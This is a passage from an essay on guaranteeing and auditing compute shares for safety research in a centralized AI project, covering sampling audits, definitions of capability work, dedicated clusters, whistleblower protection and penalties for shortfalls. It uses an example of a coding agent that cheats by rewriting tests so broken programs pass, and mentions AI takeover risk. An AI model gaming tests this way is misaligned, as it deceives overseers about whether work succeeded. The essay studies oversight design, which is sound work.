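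The company might publish its figures every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capability category. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to appear in the sample, so splitting a large mislabeled project into many small ones wouldn't help hide it.

Suppose 5% of the compute in the non-capability category is actually used for capability research. The chance that 30 independent draws include at least one mislabeled project is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the reader recognizes only half of the mislabeled projects, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 53%. That is fairly good for a single report, and a company that kept mislabeling work would face a new sample every two weeks.

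**Outside audit.** An independent auditor then checks the disclosure. No such public audit seems to exist yet, though Anthropic has taken some steps toward one. When it published its estimate that safety work used 6% of its research compute, it also said it would embed evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. According to 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), an outside check of the 6% would require Anthropic to publish its categories and let somebody rerun its classifier on a random sample of jobs.

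### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen want companies to use these disclosures to limit capability research to a fixed share of their compute, such as 15%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to prepare something more durable.

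A cap doesn't guarantee safety teams any chips. Dean and Larsen also show their imaginary company after a somewhat milder cut, in which capability work, including the customer use that feeds training, falls from 66% to 20% of compute. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to other research. A single project with few customers would have fewer places to put the freed chips, so its safety teams might get more of them. It would still need a separate minimum for safety, because it could otherwise leave the chips idle.

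*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) mentions Tom Davidson's criticism that compute kept out of capability research by rules is "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. The same could happen to safety compute in a single project. If capability research and safety each have 40% of the chips, a project head who takes the safety chips doubles the compute for capability research. A dedicated cluster with its own administrators would slow the head down, which is a modest argument for having one.

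### How accurate the figures could be

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could withstand serious cheating. They argue that an auditor could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures, even if the company were under heavy pressure to misreport. The figure is an estimate for an untried scheme, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, an error that size would be tolerable for a cap but large for a safety share. A project that reported 20% for safety might be providing 14%, and one that reported 5% might be providing nothing. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a reported 20% could be as low as 18.8%, which is a minor difference. A single project should therefore ask its auditor how large the error in the safety figure could be, because a small error in the total can be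 a large fraction of a small share.

Dean and Larsen fear several kinds of misreporting. Executives could lie, a group inside the company could hide work from its leaders, or staff could gradually start labeling work too generously without intending to deceive anyone. They think this unintentional misreporting could happen with two of the problems that worry them most, misclassifying capability work and using compute outside the company. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial statements, partly because executives would then check the figures more carefully.

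A company under a cap on capability research gains by making that research look small, whereas a project that has promised a minimum for safety gains by making its safety research look large. Relabeling capability work as safety work would serve both aims. But a project under a minimum could also relabel customer support, routine quality testing or ordinary security as safety work, and a capability auditor would have little reason to question those labels. An auditor of a safety promise therefore needs at least three categories: capability research, safety research and everything else.

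### Testing a definition on one project

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capability work that should meet two requirements. First, limiting the compute for such work should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their activities to escape the limit. Second, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

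Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all these aims. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information. They would rather count a harmless activity as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

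A safety team might want to stop a coding agent that sometimes cheats by rewriting a test so that a broken program passes. The team could spend a month using 20 chips to build a detector that spots this in the agent's transcripts. It could then retrain the agent for a month on 280 chips, with a penalty each time the detector spots cheating.

The detector is easy to accept as safety work, and it uses so few chips that misclassifying it would have little effect on the total. The retraining is harder to classify. An agent that can no longer rewrite the test has to learn to fix the program, so it will probably become a better programmer. A development team could also describe much of its ordinary training as an effort to reduce cheating. Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting suggests treating the retraining as capability work, which leaves 20 of the 300 chip-months, or 7%, as safety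 work.

This caution is sensible for a cap but awkward for a guaranteed share. If all 300 chip-months come out of the safety team's allocation but the auditor counts only 20 toward the guaranteed share, the project will seem to have broken its promise when it hasn't. The team would also learn to avoid research that changes the strongest models, which may be some of its most valuable work. But if the auditor counts all 300, the development teams could use the safety allocation for their own training.

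It is probably best to take the retraining from the development teams' compute, since they end up with the improved agent, and to use the safety share for the detector and for tests of whether the retraining worked. The same division seems best for monitoring, and it has the same drawback. Development teams could decline to do the retraining, so someone outside them would have to decide when it is necessary.

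Accounting rules can unintentionally discourage safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want standards that resist gaming without penalizing responsible efforts to reduce risk. These two aims conflict in the coding agent example. A project could reduce the conflict by asking a small panel to rule on borderline jobs before they start, and by publishing the rulings to all staff so that similar jobs get the same treatment.

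Even a perfect definition would measure only compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety. A low share might mean that the teams have all the chips they can use, or that the authority keeps refusing them. The log should therefore include every request that the authority refused or delayed. If the safety teams used 12% of the compute and the authority refused or delayed none of their requests, any problem is more likely to be too few staff, limited access to models, or a habit of not asking.

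### Inspecting a dedicated cluster

The size of a dedicated cluster is much easier to check than the size of a share. Inspectors could count the servers in a 1,000-chip cluster in a day or two, compare the serial numbers with purchase records, and read the electricity meter. To verify a 10% share of a 10,000-chip pool, they would need reliable job records for the whole pool.

Counting chips doesn't show whether the cluster is useful. The chips may be too old to hold the newest model, the network may be slow, or the safety teams may still be waiting for a checkpoint. The auditor could test for all of this by watching the safety teams load the current frontier model and run a standard evaluation. If they can't do it within a day, the cluster isn't adequate.

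The auditor also has to find out who uses the cluster, because development teams might borrow it so often that the safety teams rarely get to run anything large. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a way to check what a chip is doing without trusting the software. The method measures the electric current flowing into the chip, which can reveal training on a chip that its owner has declared to be idle or only running a model. An auditor might learn this way that a supposedly idle safety cluster was training models all night, but not whether the training was a safety experiment or part of a development run.

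Tools like this matter most when the two sides don't trust each other enough to share records. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools for verifying a treaty on AI training aren't ready to deploy. A national project would need these tools less, because a legislature could order it to open its logs and data centers to cleared auditors. An international project would need them more than a national project but less than a treaty would. Its members might suspect the host country of running extra jobs, and the host might not want foreign inspectors near the model weights.

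If a project promises to keep its safety cluster at a fixed proportion of its total computing power, the auditor has to measure the whole project, which brings back most of the difficulty of auditing a guaranteed share. A dedicated cluster is much easier to audit only if the project promises a fixed number of chips, and that promise quickly loses value as the project grows.

### A project without rivals

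Without domestic competitors, a single project would probably face less commercial pressure than an AI company does, and it might be easier to audit. One office could buy or lease every chip, which would give the auditor a full list to check. If no other company in the territory could build frontier models, the project would have fewer places to hide work, though a military laboratory or another agency might still have chips to lend.

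A single project would also lack some of the pressures that keep companies honest. Dean and Larsen hope that verified figures will let companies trust one another and start a "race to the top". A single project would have no domestic competitor to race, and outsiders would have no second figure for comparison. A company that reports 6% looks worse if a competitor reports 15%, but a single project can say that 6% is what safety requires, and few people would know enough to disagree.

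Safety researchers could also no longer threaten to leave for a domestic competitor, and a government could stop them from moving abroad. Secrecy rules would probably keep their complaints out of the press, so they would need a legal way to raise them. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and whistleblower protection among the gaps in dealing with AI. Both gaps would be more serious in a single project. Safety researchers should be able to show the allocation records to the auditor and to a named committee of legislators without asking permission, and the law should protect them from losing their jobs or security clearances for doing so.

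Much of this could work without full publication. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification, so cleared auditors could report to legislators in private. The project could probably also publish the percentage of its computing power that goes to safety, since nobody could work out how many chips it has from that figure alone. This would at least let the public see if the percentage fell.

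Political deadlines could replace commercial ones. A government might announce a date for a new model, or want it ready before an election, a summit or a foreign rival's next release. The project's head may find that date harder to move than a company's launch date, because missing it would embarrass the people who control the budget. Safety tests would then compete for chips with work to meet a deadline set by the same government that is supposed to protect those tests.

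It therefore matters who measures the risk. Lifland and colleagues, who would eventually prefer a legal limit on risk, warn that risk assessments are subjective and so more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. This is a greater concern when the government is also the developer. Compute shares are a crude measure, but a minister would find a count of chip-hours harder to dispute than a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable.

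### What published plans provide

Public plans for centralized development cover who may build AI in more detail than how to divide the chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, an international effort to slow the development of frontier AI. Larsen lists as an alternative a "CERN for AI", in which an international project would develop frontier AI and regulation would keep every other project well behind. Larsen adds that nobody has publicly worked through any alternative as a concrete scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and that the alternatives are therefore more likely to have hidden difficulties. A more abstract plan can easily postpone questions such as how to divide compute between safety and development.

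Larsen says the Plan A team is especially uncertain about some parts of the plan, including how the United States should govern AI. He invites better proposals for a regulator that would have good internal incentives and resist capture by the industry it regulates. Whoever enforces a safety share in a single project would need the same qualities. Such people might be harder to find for a single project, since most of the relevant experts would work for it, have worked for it, or hope to.

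The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, is a stricter version of centralization. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban anyone else from doing so. The proposal describes a consortium focused on safety but leaves aside the detailed rules for enforcing the ban. That focus would help, but the safety and development teams would still want the same chips before a major training run, so the members would need an allocation rule and someone to check that it is followed.

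The European Union has gone further toward a duty to provide compute, though its guidance is for companies. Its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree that top management will oversee resources, including compute, staff, money and information, for the people who manage the most serious risks. Under the code, companies should also give their evaluators enough compute to run long tests, run several tests at once and repeat them.

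The code requires "appropriate" or "adequate" resources and sets no percentage. This has some advantages over a fixed share, because the amount can grow if a new model needs more testing, and a company can't satisfy the duty by giving its evaluators 20% of a resource they can't use. But an evaluator who asks for 500 chips and receives 200 would have to prove that 200 is inadequate, probably as the release date approaches. The law behind the code also exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it might not cover a secret government project.

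A single project could use both kinds of rule. A guaranteed percentage would protect long-term research, where nobody can say how much compute is adequate. For tests before a release, the rule could require enough compute to finish a listed set of evaluations and repeat any with unclear results. An auditor can check whether the tests are complete without judging whether the budget was generous.

### When an audit finds a shortfall

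An audit protects the safety teams only if a shortfall has consequences. Suppose a project with 10,000 chips promises its safety teams 20% of them for 90 days, or 180,000 chip-days, and an audit finds that they received 14%. The project owes them 54,000 chip-days. To make up the shortfall within 30 days, it would have to give them 1,800 chips on top of their usual 2,000.

Requiring the project only to return the compute it took would be a weak penalty. A project head who needed chips before a release could take them, publish the model, and return the compute a month later, when the safety tests could no longer affect the decision to release. The rule should therefore delay any release until the project has returned the compute and the safety teams have finished the tests they missed. The head would then gain little time by taking the chips. If the project took compute from long-term research,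 it could return more than it took, for example three chip-days for every two.

Auditors also work too slowly to be the only safeguard. If they report every two weeks and need another week to check the records, their findings may arrive after the release. The safety teams notice a shortfall much sooner, because they can see their own jobs waiting. They should have a live view of the scheduler's records and the right to take a complaint to an outside board, which would have to answer within a day or two. The auditors would concentrate on what the safety teams can't see, such as an unlisted data center or development work labeled as safety work.

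People outside the project would need to fund and appoint the board and the auditor. If the project chose its own auditor, that auditor might have no other client of the same kind and would have a strong reason to keep this one happy. A national project could use the legislature's audit office, with some technical staff on long contracts. An international project could let each member government nominate auditors and require them to work in mixed-nationality teams, so that no country's auditors could approve the figures alone.
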